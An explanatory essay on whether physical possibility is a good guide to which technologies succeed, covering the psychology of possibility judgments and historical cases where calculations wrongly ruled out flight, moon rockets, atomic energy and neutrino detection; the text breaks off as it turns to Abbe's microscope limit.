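# Is physical possibility a reliable guide to which technologies will succeed?

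## What does it mean to call a technology possible or impossible?

People who hear of a proposed technology, such as a flying car, a fusion power station or a cure for ageing, often begin by asking whether physics allows it. If the answer is no, they drop the subject. If it is yes, they tend to treat the rest as a matter of time and money. But people sometimes misjudge what is possible. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research on judgments of possibility, gives examples of two errors, dismissing technologies that are possible and pursuing ones that are not. Confident critics argued that radio signals could not cross an ocean and that flying machines could not leave the ground, and were proved wrong within their own lifetimes. Inventors have also spent years working on perpetual motion machines, which cannot run.

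Physicists are the natural people to ask whether a technology is possible. Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?* argues that academic physicists have the training to separate the possible from fantasy on subjects such as teleportation, artificial gravity and nuclear fusion. That training helps them judge whether a device would break a law of nature, but the questioner also wants to know whether anyone can build it by 2040 at a price people will pay, which is mostly not a question for physics.

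### Physics, feasibility and the market

A technology is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone knows how to make it. It is feasible if people could make it with the methods, materials and money they have now or can expect to have by a stated date. It succeeds commercially if enough people buy it, at a price that covers its cost, to keep it in production. A technology that succeeds commercially must be feasible, and a feasible technology must be physically possible, but a technology can be physically possible without being feasible, or feasible without succeeding commercially.

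Flying to work by rocket pack is physically possible and fails on both other counts. Around 1960 a rocket pack could carry one person a few hundred metres, about as far as the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, points out. It flew for 21 seconds, and sixty years of further work raised that to about 30. The trouble is that the pack has to hold up its own fuel. To hover, the motor must balance the weight of pilot, pack and remaining fuel at every moment, and it follows that

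$m_0/m_1 = e^{gt/v}$

where $m_0$ is the mass at take-off, $m_1$ the mass once the fuel has gone, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $t$ the time in the air and $v$ the speed of the exhaust. Take $v$ as 1,200 metres per second, which is roughly right for the hydrogen peroxide motors of the period. Twenty seconds in the air then needs fuel weighing about 18% as much as the pilot and the empty pack. Ten minutes needs 133 times as much as the pilot and the empty pack, or about 16 tonnes for a combined 120 kilograms. No law of nature forbids this, but nobody could wear it.

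Most arguments about a technology's prospects are about whether it will *pan out*, meaning that it will work as claimed, at a useful scale, by the date when someone judges the claim. This requires more than physical possibility, but it doesn't require profit. Changing the date or the scale can reverse the verdict.

Whether the mobile telephone had succeeded by 1950 depends on the claim being judged. Companies in many cities offered car phones from the late 1940s, but the equipment filled the boot of a car, and a city's airwaves had room for only dozens of calls at a time. The claim that a driver could make a telephone call had proved true by 1950, while the claim that millions of people would carry telephones had failed, and would still have looked like a failure in 1970. Evans argues that no engineer could have started on the necessary improvements in 1947, because they depended on the computer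 industry, which barely existed, and on methods of sharing radio spectrum that nobody had worked out. By 1977 both were available, though the laws of physics had not changed.

Whether a technology counts as a success also depends on how the claim about it is worded. Thomas Edison expected people to use sound recording for sermons. His invention was a disappointment if judged as a sermon machine, even though it was one of the great successes of the nineteenth century as a way to store and replay sound.

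### Labels and outcomes

A feasibility label is a judgment, made before the outcome is known, that a technological claim is "possible" or "impossible". Each label can be paired with either of two outcomes, which gives four combinations.

| | It worked | It did not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Called impossible** | Powered flight | Perpetual motion |
| **Called possible** | The pocket telephone, from the 1970s | The nuclear-powered aircraft |

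It is easy to find anecdotes for any of the four boxes, so judging how good the labels are requires knowing how often each combination occurs. Whether physical possibility is a reliable guide is also two questions, which may have different answers. How often do technologies that people call impossible fail, and how often do those they call possible work?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people propose 1,000 technologies and 50 of them succeed. Experts called 200 of the 1,000 impossible, and 2 of those succeeded. They called the other 800 possible, and 48 of those succeeded. Calling a technology impossible therefore correctly predicted failure 99% of the time, while calling one possible correctly predicted success only 6% of the time.

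Both figures need comparing with the base rate, the share of all claims of a given kind that prove true, which here is 5%. Someone who knew no physics and predicted failure for everything would have been right 95% of the time, so the experts' 99% is less impressive than it sounds. It is still useful, because it lowers the chance of success from 5% to 1%. Learning that experts called something possible should raise a listener's estimate of that chance only from 5% to 6%.

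Forecasts stated as probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur. The labels "possible" and "impossible" are hard to check in this way. "Impossible" amounts to a probability of zero or very near it, so a few successes are enough to discredit it, whereas "possible" is compatible with almost any probability.

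Hindsight bias also affects any attempt to fill in the table from history. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, or how likely someone had said it was.

### Grounds for saying "impossible"

An impossibility argument is a chain of reasoning from laws, assumptions and numbers to the conclusion that something cannot be done. Many claims that a technology is impossible rest on much less. The grounds people offer fall into a rough order, from strongest to weakest, by how much would have to be wrong for the technology to work.

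1. *Conflict with a well-tested law.* A machine that did useful work for ever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, and for it to run, more than a century and a half of measurements would have to be misleading. The weak point here is usually the match between the law and the claim. Goulding and colleagues describe turning lead into gold as physically impossible, and by chemical means, which were all the alchemists had, it is. Nuclear physics permits it. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that collisions between beams of lead nuclei had produced gold, in amounts of some trillionths of a gram. (So the alchemists' goal is physically possible and has still not panned out.)

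2. *A theorem with assumptions.* In 1842 Samuel Earnshaw proved a result which implies that no arrangement of fixed permanent magnets can hold another such magnet steadily in mid-air. The proof is correct, and magnetic levitation trains float all the same. Their designers use superconductors, or electromagnets whose current a control system adjusts many times a second, and the theorem covers neither. For a technology to get past a valid theorem, the mathematics need not be wrong. It is enough that one assumption does not hold for the device in question.

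3. *A calculation about one design.* The rocket pack figures above rule out a ten-minute flight on a hydrogen peroxide motor. They have no bearing on a pack with small jet turbines, which draw most of the gas they expel from the surrounding air, and pilots have flown packs of that kind for several minutes. Some of the case against powered flight consisted of calculations about particular designs.

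4. *No known method.* Here the speaker knows of no law, theorem or calculation against the technology, only that nobody can say how to build it. Evans turns this into a useful test by asking whether a technology has a roadmap, meaning that its developers know what to do next. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had one in 1903 (metal in place of wood and fabric, then more and bigger engines), and Louis Blériot flew the English Channel six years later. As a test of feasibility by a given date this seems sound. As a ground for "impossible" it is weak, because a missing method may turn up, and sooner than informed people expect. Evans's own essay, written in 2017, supplies an example. It held that voice interfaces had no roadmap to general usefulness without general AI, which was a few decades away at best. By the end of 2023 the chatbot ChatGPT was answering open-ended spoken questions.

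5. *Intuition.* The claim just sounds absurd. *Existing Absurd Technologies*, a forum post that collects working inventions which ought to sound absurd, begins with the computer and invites readers to picture how Benjamin Franklin or the physicist Ernest Rutherford would have received the idea of a machine that calculates with electricity, fast enough to represent nearly anything as calculation. No law known to either of them stood in its way. It would merely have been unlike anything they had met.

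People do not always say which of these grounds they have, and they may not know. A scientist who finds an idea ridiculous can usually produce a calculation against it, and listeners then assume that the calculation is why the scientist rejects the idea.

### How people judge possibility

Psychologists have studied intuitive judgments of what is possible, at first in children. In the founding experiment, *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children between 4 and 8, and adults for comparison, whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple. Some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The interesting ones were strange but possible, such as drinking onion juice or growing a beard down to one's toes.

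Adults accepted the strange events about as readily as the ordinary ones. Children aged 4 to 6 mostly said the strange events could not happen, and 8-year-olds accepted more of them but still far fewer than adults did. Children of every age answered as adults did about the ordinary and the impossible events, so they were not generally confused. They also accepted some unlikely events, generally understanding that someone drawing blindly from a bag of ten blue marbles and one red one could get the red one. Several research groups have since replicated the main finding, including in China and Iran.

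In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) tested whether children hear "could this happen?" as "would this normally happen?". They asked 4- to 7-year-olds whether anyone had ever done such things, and whether a person who reported one could be telling the truth. The children mostly said no to these questions as well.

Shtulman and Carey proposed that a child looks for circumstances that would bring an event about and, on finding none, concludes that it cannot happen. This explanation resembles the fourth ground above, but later experiments cast doubt on it. In one, 6- and 7-year-olds could describe how a person might come to own a peacock (from a pet shop, say) but still denied that anyone could own one. In another, experimenters explained how a juicer works. The explanation made children more likely to believe that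 cauliflower juice was possible when the example was pickle juice, but not when it was apple juice. Children were swayed by hearing of something similar that had already happened. Goulding and colleagues, who review these studies, conclude that no single account explains all the results.

Seeing an event may also help people judge whether it is possible. WHQR (2024), a public radio station, carried a report on toddlers who learned a new object's name better after watching a seemingly impossible event involving it. In the same report, Shtulman says that children are worse at telling the improbable from the impossible when they have no physical evidence in front of them. People judging a proposed technology are in a similar position, since they have only a description.

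Adults do not always make the children's mistake. In a 2013 study by Shtulman and Tong, many adults accepted that surgeons could one day transplant a brain or that people could cross the Milky Way, although nobody knows how to do either. Adults may look for something that would prevent an event, and call the event possible if nothing comes to mind. If so, they would be too ready to call a technology possible when they have never heard of its obstacles. But this does not explain why most people think a person could live to 120 and not to 200, when few could name a biological barrier between the two ages. They may just be comparing each age with those of the oldest people they have heard of.

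Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, tested that idea on 80 events that ranged from the ordinary to the absurd. One group of adults rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen, and a separate group rated whether they had heard of it, or something similar, happening. The events' average ratings correlated at 0.92. Much of that correlation was inevitable, since people have never heard of anything like the plainly impossible events and know the ordinary ones well. The correlation of 0.61 among the 18 events in between is more informative, but it is only suggestive. Eighteen events is a small number, averages don't show how any one person reasons, and only 120 of the 303 people tested passed the attention checks and other criteria, though the full sample gave a similar correlation of 0.57.

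If the finding holds up, adults often call something impossible because they can't think of anything like it. That makes their judgment a poor guide to inventions, since the important ones tend to be unlike what came before. Similarity can also make a technology seem more feasible than it is. People may accept brain transplants because surgeons already transplant hearts, and in 1960 the rocket pack had much in common with the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

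People also use the word "impossible" loosely. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked American adults to sort short descriptions of events into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense, which they did consistently. When asked to rate the events' likelihood from 0 to 100, people gave the great majority of their ratings for impossible events at the bottom of the scale. They did the same for nonsense, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, and there was no statistically detectable difference between the two. Yet some of the "impossible" events deserve a higher rating than nonsense. One was baking a cake inside a freezer, which Hu and colleagues class as a violation of thermodynamics, but it is one only if the freezer is running and nobody has put a heater in it.

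## Why did calculations rule out flight, moon rockets and atomic energy?

The verdict on the cake in the freezer depended on an unstated condition. Scientists have made much the same mistake even when they wrote out their calculations in full. Several of the best-known false verdicts of the twentieth century came from people who started from sound laws and did the arithmetic mostly correctly, but left something out. Because they published their reasoning, readers can find what was missing.

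### Newcomb's flying machines

Simon Newcomb, probably the most famous American astronomer of his day, thought that no heavier-than-air machine would carry a person any useful distance. In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Each square foot of its wings must therefore hold up twice as much. He concluded that small machines have the advantage, and that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

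He came back to the subject in an essay of 1903, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. This time he supposed that an inventor had made a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. If it weighs $w$ and can lift a load $b$, a copy $s$ times as large can lift

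$s^2(w+b) - s^3w$

since the total lift grows as the square of the size and the machine's own weight as the cube. Say the machine weighs a third as much as its button. A copy of twice the size then lifts 2.7 buttons, in line with Newcomb's own estimate of two or three. The load peaks at about 3.2 buttons, and a copy four times the original size can only just lift itself. No copy of that machine will ever carry a person.

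The geometry is correct, and it is one reason why no bird weighs as much as a horse. But it applies only to exact copies flying at the same speed, and an inventor need not meet either condition. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could escape the law by changing the model as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law covered only machines built on the same model. He then joked about an excursion party carried by humming-birds, asked how anyone would combine their forces, and did not soften his conclusion to account for Bell's point.

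In the same essay, Newcomb also explained that a flat plate can support any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine with every dimension doubled needs to fly only 41% faster to support eight times the weight. Flying faster takes more power, so the argument should then have been about how much power engines could produce for their weight. Newcomb wrote about steam and electricity. The Wrights built a petrol engine that weighed about 80 kilograms and produced about 12 horsepower, which was enough to fly.

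Newcomb also worried about materials. In 1901 he wrote that one might hope for a man-carrying machine if a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick could weigh no more than a ton and be as rigid as a board. Aluminium is very nearly light enough, but a sheet that thin would flop. The Wrights got stiffness from the shape of their aeroplane instead. They stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced two wings against each other with struts and wire, like the sides of a bridge. The whole aeroplane weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot.

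His worry about landing had a similar flaw. He argued that only speed holds the machine up, so it would fall once the pilot slowed down. He imagined it travelling at several hundred feet per second, a speed that came from the wing in his example, which was ten feet square. The Wrights' wings had five times the area and flew at about 45 feet per second, slow enough to land on skids in the sand.

Newcomb also had a better argument, drawn from history. People had hardly ever solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors unless someone had first discovered an agency those predecessors had never conceived of. Recent inventions such as the telegraph were therefore no reason to expect one that people had sought in vain for centuries. This base-rate argument is sound in form, but Newcomb overestimated how much novelty flight required. He thought it would take a substance a hundred times as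 strong as steel together with some unsuspected force, or else a way to reverse gravity. A light petrol engine and better measurements of how air pushes on curved wings turned out to be enough.

He concluded that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would carry people long distances through the air, and declared this demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted this against him in 1911, after the pilot Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York in stages.

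### Bickerton, Campbell and the moon rocket

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Ernest Rutherford, published a much shorter argument against reaching the Moon. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke included it in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long passages from that book.

To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles, or 11 kilometres, per second. Bickerton gave the kinetic energy of one gram at that speed, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, as 15,180 calories. One gram of nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive known, releases less than 1,500. The explosive therefore had less than a tenth of the energy it needed to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry, and he judged the proposal "basically impossible".

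Both numbers are right, but Clarke made two objections to how Bickerton used them. One is that rocket builders want energy rather than explosive violence, and kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does. That is true, but even hydrogen and oxygen, about the most energetic combination that rockets commonly use, release less than 4,000 calories per gram, which is still too little to reach the moon by Bickerton's reasoning.

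Clarke's other objection is fatal to Bickerton's calculation, which treats the nitroglycerine as if all of it had to escape Earth's gravity. A rocket can burn its fuel near the ground and leave the exhaust behind, provided that enough of the energy goes into the payload. When the Soviet probe Lunik II set off for the Moon in 1959, most of its several hundred tons of fuel never rose more than a few miles above Russia, and half a ton of payload reached the Moon.

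The mistake persisted. In August 1935 the New Zealand newspaper columnist Kickshaws, in *Random Notes*, compared the just over 15,000 calories needed with dynamite's 1,500. He reached the same verdict as Bickerton in nearly the same words, without mentioning him. He thought it would take an explosive some fifty times as powerful as any known.

How much fuel does a rocket really need? It moves forward by throwing mass backward. Each time it expels a small fraction of its mass, its speed rises by that fraction of the exhaust speed, and adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation:

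$\Delta V = v \ln(m_0/m_1)$, or equivalently $m_0/m_1 = e^{\Delta V/v}$

Here $\Delta V$ is the total change of speed the engines must supply. The symbols $v$ and $m_0/m_1$ (the mass ratio) mean the same as in the rocket pack formula, which is the special case where $\Delta V = gt$.

If all the energy in Bickerton's nitroglycerine went into its exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. Escaping Earth would then require a mass ratio of about 24, or 23 kilograms of explosive for each kilogram that escapes. This is more than the tenfold minimum Clarke mentioned, because the exhaust carries away some of the energy. Nitroglycerine would be a poor choice of propellant, but the ratio is finite, so its energy content does not make escape impossible.

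A return trip with a landing requires a larger total change in speed, about 16 kilometres per second if the Earth's atmosphere slows the rocket at the end. Leaving the Earth takes about 11.2 of this, landing on the Moon about 2.4 and leaving it another 2.4. The mass ratio depends heavily on the exhaust speed.

| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio to escape the Earth (11.2 km/s) | Mass ratio for the Moon and back (16 km/s) |
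|---|---|---|
| 2 km/s | 270 | 2,981 |
| 3 km/s | 42 | 207 |
| 4 km/s | 16 | 55 |

Doubling the exhaust speed reduces the mass ratio to its square root. A forecaster who underestimates the exhaust speed by a factor of two therefore overestimates the mass of a rocket for the round trip by a factor of more than fifty. Soon after the Second World War, Time magazine reported a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth. That is a mass ratio of 81, which corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 2.5 kilometres per second, reasonable for the engines of the 1940s.

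No single rocket could be 98% fuel and still have room for tanks, engines and a crew. Designers solve this with stages, dropping each empty tank and its engines before lighting the next. Each stage has a ratio of the rocket's mass before the burn to its mass after, and these ratios multiply. If each of three burns leaves the rocket with just over a quarter of the mass it had when the burn began, the combined ratio is about 55. Counting the discarded tanks and engines, the ratio of launch mass to final mass is higher still.

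The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell knew all this mathematics, but in a 1941 paper on rocket flight to the Moon in the *Philosophical Magazine*, he calculated that carrying one pound of payload there and back would take a million-ton rocket. The Saturn V that launched Apollo 11 in 1969 weighed about 2,900 tonnes, and the capsule that came home weighed just under 5 tonnes, so each pound returned took about a quarter of a ton at take-off. Campbell's estimate was nearly four million times too high.

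The mass ratio is $e$ raised to the speed change divided by the exhaust speed, so a modest error in that exponent produces a huge error in the ratio. Campbell's ratio was about two billion, or $e$ to the power of 21, while the Saturn V's was about 600, or $e$ to the power of 6.4. His exponent was therefore a little over three times too large. Clarke, who discussed the paper in *Profiles of the Future*, accepted the mathematics but blamed two assumptions. Campbell had chosen a wasteful path, and his rocket accelerated so gently that it burned most of its fuel holding itself up near the Earth. A rocket that climbs straight up with a thrust of twice its weight uses half of that thrust to counter gravity. With a thrust only a tenth greater than its weight, it uses about nine-tenths and behaves much like the rocket pack.

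Better assumptions were available before he wrote. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, had calculated in 1919 that a rocket could carry a charge of flash powder to the Moon. Goddard (1921), in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, answered popular objections to the idea. In March 1926, the year of Bickerton's paper, he flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which weighed ten pounds and rose 41 feet. In Britain, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, a committee of the British Interplanetary Society designed a moon rocket in the late 1930s, with Clarke, then about 20, as its astronomer. Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) relates that when someone asked Clarke during the war how big such a rocket would be, he said it would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral. The Saturn V's height was within a few feet of that. So close a match was partly luck, but the enthusiasts had the scale about right, while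 Campbell was wrong by a factor of millions.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi on atomic energy

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei held enormous amounts of energy, but they had no way to get more out than they put in. That September, according to newspaper reports, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine".

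His reason was that splitting atoms took far more energy than it released. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy), and the proton that caused it carried only about half a million. But the nucleus is a tiny target that repels protons, so nearly all of them missed. Roughly one in a hundred million hit, so the experiment used 50 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, less than a millionth as much. A more intense beam would not have helped, because the energy used and the energy released would have risen together.

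Rutherford had assumed that the experimenter would have to supply the energy to start every nuclear reaction separately. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, Clarke wrote that Rutherford had failed to allow for the discovery of a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. That isn't quite right, because the lithium reaction already did so whenever a proton hit a nucleus. Clarke came closer when he compared what was missing to a fire, in which a match lights one corner of a sheet of paper and the burning corner lights the rest.

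Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and saw the gap within days or weeks. The neutron, discovered only the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, they could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the number of reactions would exceed the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Szilard filed a patent on the idea in 1934, but he did not know which element would behave this way. Over the following years he tried several that did not, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it.

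That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split in two. When the news reached America in January 1939, Szilard wanted to know whether the split released spare neutrons. Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons who had recently moved to New York, called this a "remote possibility". Szilard later recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

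One reason to put the chance higher was that heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones. A uranium nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron has 144 neutrons. It can split into barium and krypton, whose stable nuclei have about 130 between them. Some of the extra neutrons could turn into protons, but others would probably fly out. By March several teams had measured two or more neutrons released per split, and in December 1942 Fermi himself ran the first reactor, in Chicago.

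The project could still have failed because uranium-235 is scarce. Slow neutrons split this isotope readily and uranium-238 hardly at all, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that every route to a bomb may have depended on that small fraction, including the route through plutonium, which engineers make in reactors. The Chicago reactor was mostly nearly inert material with a little uranium-235 spread through it. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, and in two billion years it will make up only about 0.14% of natural uranium, too little for a reactor of that kind. So perhaps nuclear weapons were very nearly impossible and Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was sensible, though Yudkowsky could not see why it should be ten rather than two or fifty.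 However, Fermi cannot have had uranium-235 in mind, because Niels Bohr worked out its role in February 1939, shortly after Fermi gave his estimate.

It is also hard to show that an estimate of ten per cent was wrong, since only a series of such estimates could reveal whether Fermi's were too low. Fermi, unlike Rutherford, had given a number that a listener could weigh against the stakes, as Rabi immediately did.

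### Bethe and Peierls on the neutrino

In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino, an unseen particle that would account for energy missing from beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. In April 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls asked in *Nature* whether anyone could detect it. They reasoned that if nuclei can emit neutrinos, they must also sometimes absorb passing ones. The same force governs both processes, and beta decay is extremely slow by nuclear standards, so absorption must be extremely rare.

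To put a number on it they needed the cross-section, which is the target area that a nucleus presents to the neutrino. They took the decay time $t$ of a typical radioactive nucleus and combined it with the natural units of length and time for the electron:

$\sigma < \dfrac{1}{t}\left(\dfrac{\hbar}{mc}\right)^2\dfrac{\hbar}{mc^2}$

Here $m$ is the electron's mass, $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The length is about $3.9\times10^{-11}$ centimetres and the time is about $1.3\times10^{-21}$ seconds. With a decay time of three minutes, the limit is roughly $10^{-44}$ square centimetres. A neutrino would on average pass through about a thousand light-years of solid matter before hitting anything. Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

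Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the neutrino in 1956, beside a nuclear reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina. They measured a cross-section of about $6\times10^{-44}$ square centimetres. The 1934 estimate, a one-line calculation, was within a factor of ten of this value.

They succeeded because of the other quantities in the sum. The rate of events in a detector is the flux of neutrinos, multiplied by the number of target particles and by the cross-section. The reactor sent about $10^{13}$ neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) through each square centimetre of the detector every second. The targets were the hydrogen nuclei in water, and 200 litres of water contain about $1.3\times10^{28}$ of them. So

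$10^{13} \times 1.3\times10^{28} \times 6\times10^{-44} \approx 0.008$ events per second

or 28 an hour. Cowan and Reines recorded about three an hour, since their apparatus caught only around a tenth of the events. They could pick these out from the background because each one left a double signal, a flash from a positron (the electron's positively charged counterpart) and then, some microseconds later, another as cadmium dissolved in the water swallowed a neutron. The rate also fell when the reactor shut down.

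A 1934 source of about three grams of radium would undergo $10^{11}$ decays per second. Even if each decay gave off a neutrino with enough energy to be detected, the flux a metre away would be about 800,000 per square centimetre per second. By the same formula, the 200 litres of water would then register one event in roughly fifty years, and nobody could have told it from a stray cosmic ray. Bethe and Peierls had implicitly assumed that neutrinos would continue to come from small radioactive samples, but a reactor is more than ten million times as strong a source.

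### Clarke's two failures

Clarke sorted mistakes like these into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, someone reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. He thought failures of nerve were more common and failures of imagination more forgivable.

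The errors of Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell were what Clarke called failures of nerve. The means of flight already existed when Newcomb wrote, and rocket pioneers had published their theory before Bickerton and Campbell wrote. Clarke's main examples of failures of imagination were Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that astronomers would never know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by their light, proved Comte wrong within a few decades. Clarke also imagined telling a physicist of about 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal, brought suddenly together, would release as much energy as thousands of tons of coal. The physicist could have rejected the claim by ruling out every source of energy then known to science.

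The word "nerve" makes the error sound like a defect of character, which the texts don't really support. Bickerton erred by comparing the wrong two quantities, not out of timidity, and Campbell erred by choosing a bad flight path. The distinction works better if it depends on whether the fact that refuted the argument was already known when its author wrote. A colleague could have corrected the argument at the time only if that fact was known.

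Some of the people Clarke mocked had made only modest claims. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate missile with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years", and that he did not think anyone in the world knew how to build one. The Soviet Union first flew a missile with that range in 1957, arguably "many years" later. Bush was judging feasibility, not physical possibility. His worst advice was that the public should disregard such weapons.

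Clarke's examples led him to what he called his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong. In physics, he added, "elderly" means over thirty. He was joking about the age, but readers have often taken the law seriously as a rule for discounting experts. The scientists' ages do not fit it well. Newcomb was 68 in 1903 and Bickerton 84 in 1926, but Bethe was 27 and Peierls 26 when they ruled out detecting the neutrino. In March 1936 a reviewer in *Nature* dismissed a book on space travel as "essentially impracticable" and warned readers against the analogy with aeroplanes. Clarke identified the reviewer from his initials as Richard Woolley, later Astronomer Royal, who was then 29.

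The first half of Clarke's law is hard to refute, because almost any outcome is consistent with calling something possible. The second half is a claim about how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Clarke supported it with a collection of their failures, which is not a fair sample of what experts have rejected.

### Was any of these errors justified?

In the same LessWrong post, Yudkowsky asked for cases in which scientists were wrongly pessimistic but had reasoned well from the evidence of their day. He was wary of the word "justifiable", because anyone who looks hard enough can find excuses for almost any mistake. His stricter test was whether the case for the technology would have been weaker than the case against it if both sides had argued only from what people knew at the time. He also excluded technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive, since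 a pessimist about those was not really wrong.

Newcomb fails this test badly. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered aeroplane weighing about 11 kilograms for most of a mile over the Potomac river, with Bell watching. Five years later, Newcomb predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Otto Lilienthal had also made about two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s, landing safely from nearly all of them before a crash killed him. In Newcomb's favour, Langley's full-sized machine had fallen into the river two weeks before the 1903 essay appeared. Newcomb could reasonably doubt any particular inventor, but he could not reasonably claim to have demonstrated impossibility, especially after conceding Bell's point.

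Bickerton fails too, since Goddard had published the correct calculation seven years earlier. Campbell has slightly more excuse, because in 1941 no large rocket had flown in public view and some of his inputs were open to dispute. Even so, he could have varied them. Anyone who works out a mass ratio of two billion from an exponential formula has good reason to check what happens when the exponent falls by half. (The answer is about 45,000.)

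Rutherford's case is harder to judge. He was right about firing protons at nuclei. But he also dismissed any source of power from the transformation of atoms, when physicists had known of the neutron for only eighteen months and had barely begun to see what it could do. Szilard's reply shows that it was possible at the time to see that the broader claim didn't follow. But Szilard could not name a suitable element, and after five years of looking he had nearly given up. In 1934 the evidence against atomic power was a well-measured failure, while the case for it depended on the hope that some unidentified substance would behave as needed. Long odds against it were therefore reasonable, though "moonshine" overstated them.

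Fermi put the chance at ten per cent rather than zero, so Yudkowsky's test applies to his estimate only loosely. If he was estimating the chance that fission releases neutrons, ten per cent looks low even given what physicists knew in January 1939. The figure is much easier to defend as a guess about a working bomb, because many more things had to go right.

Bethe and Peierls come closest to what Yudkowsky was looking for. Anyone predicting in 1934 that neutrinos would be detected would have had to assume a source millions of times stronger than any in existence, with no known process to power it, and a type of detector that nobody built until around 1950. Szilard had filed his patent on the chain reaction only weeks before their letter appeared, but he could not have named the fuel. Bethe and Peierls had the cross-section about right and drew the conclusion that any competent colleague would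 have drawn. If they had limited it to the sources then known, it would not have needed correcting 22 years later.

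## What happens to the limits that science seems to set?

Bethe and Peierls calculated the neutrino's cross-section correctly and still ruled out an experiment that later worked. Several limits in science textbooks have a similar history. When a technology passes one of them, the limit may have been false, or it may still be true and engineers have found a case that its assumptions do not cover, as the designers of magnetic trains did with Earnshaw's theorem.

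### Abbe's limit and the STED microscope

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light spreads out when it passes through a small structure, and the finer the structure, the wider the angle. If the lens does not catch the spread light, it cannot form an image of the detail. The smallest distance at which two points still look separate is

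$d = \dfrac{\lambda}{2n\sin\alpha}$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $n$ the refractive index of whatever lies between sample and lens, and $\alpha$ half the angle of the cone of light that the lens takes in. The product $n\sin\alpha$, called the numerical aperture, is about 1.4 in a good lens used with oil. For green light of 500 nanometres, $d$ is then about 180 nanometres. A typical bacterium is ten times as long as that, but many viruses and nearly all proteins are smaller.

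One way past the limit, as the formula shows, is to use a shorter wavelength. The electron microscopes of the 1930s did this, but they need a vacuum and their beams kill living cells. For more than a century, biologists took about 200 nanometres as the limit for living cells.

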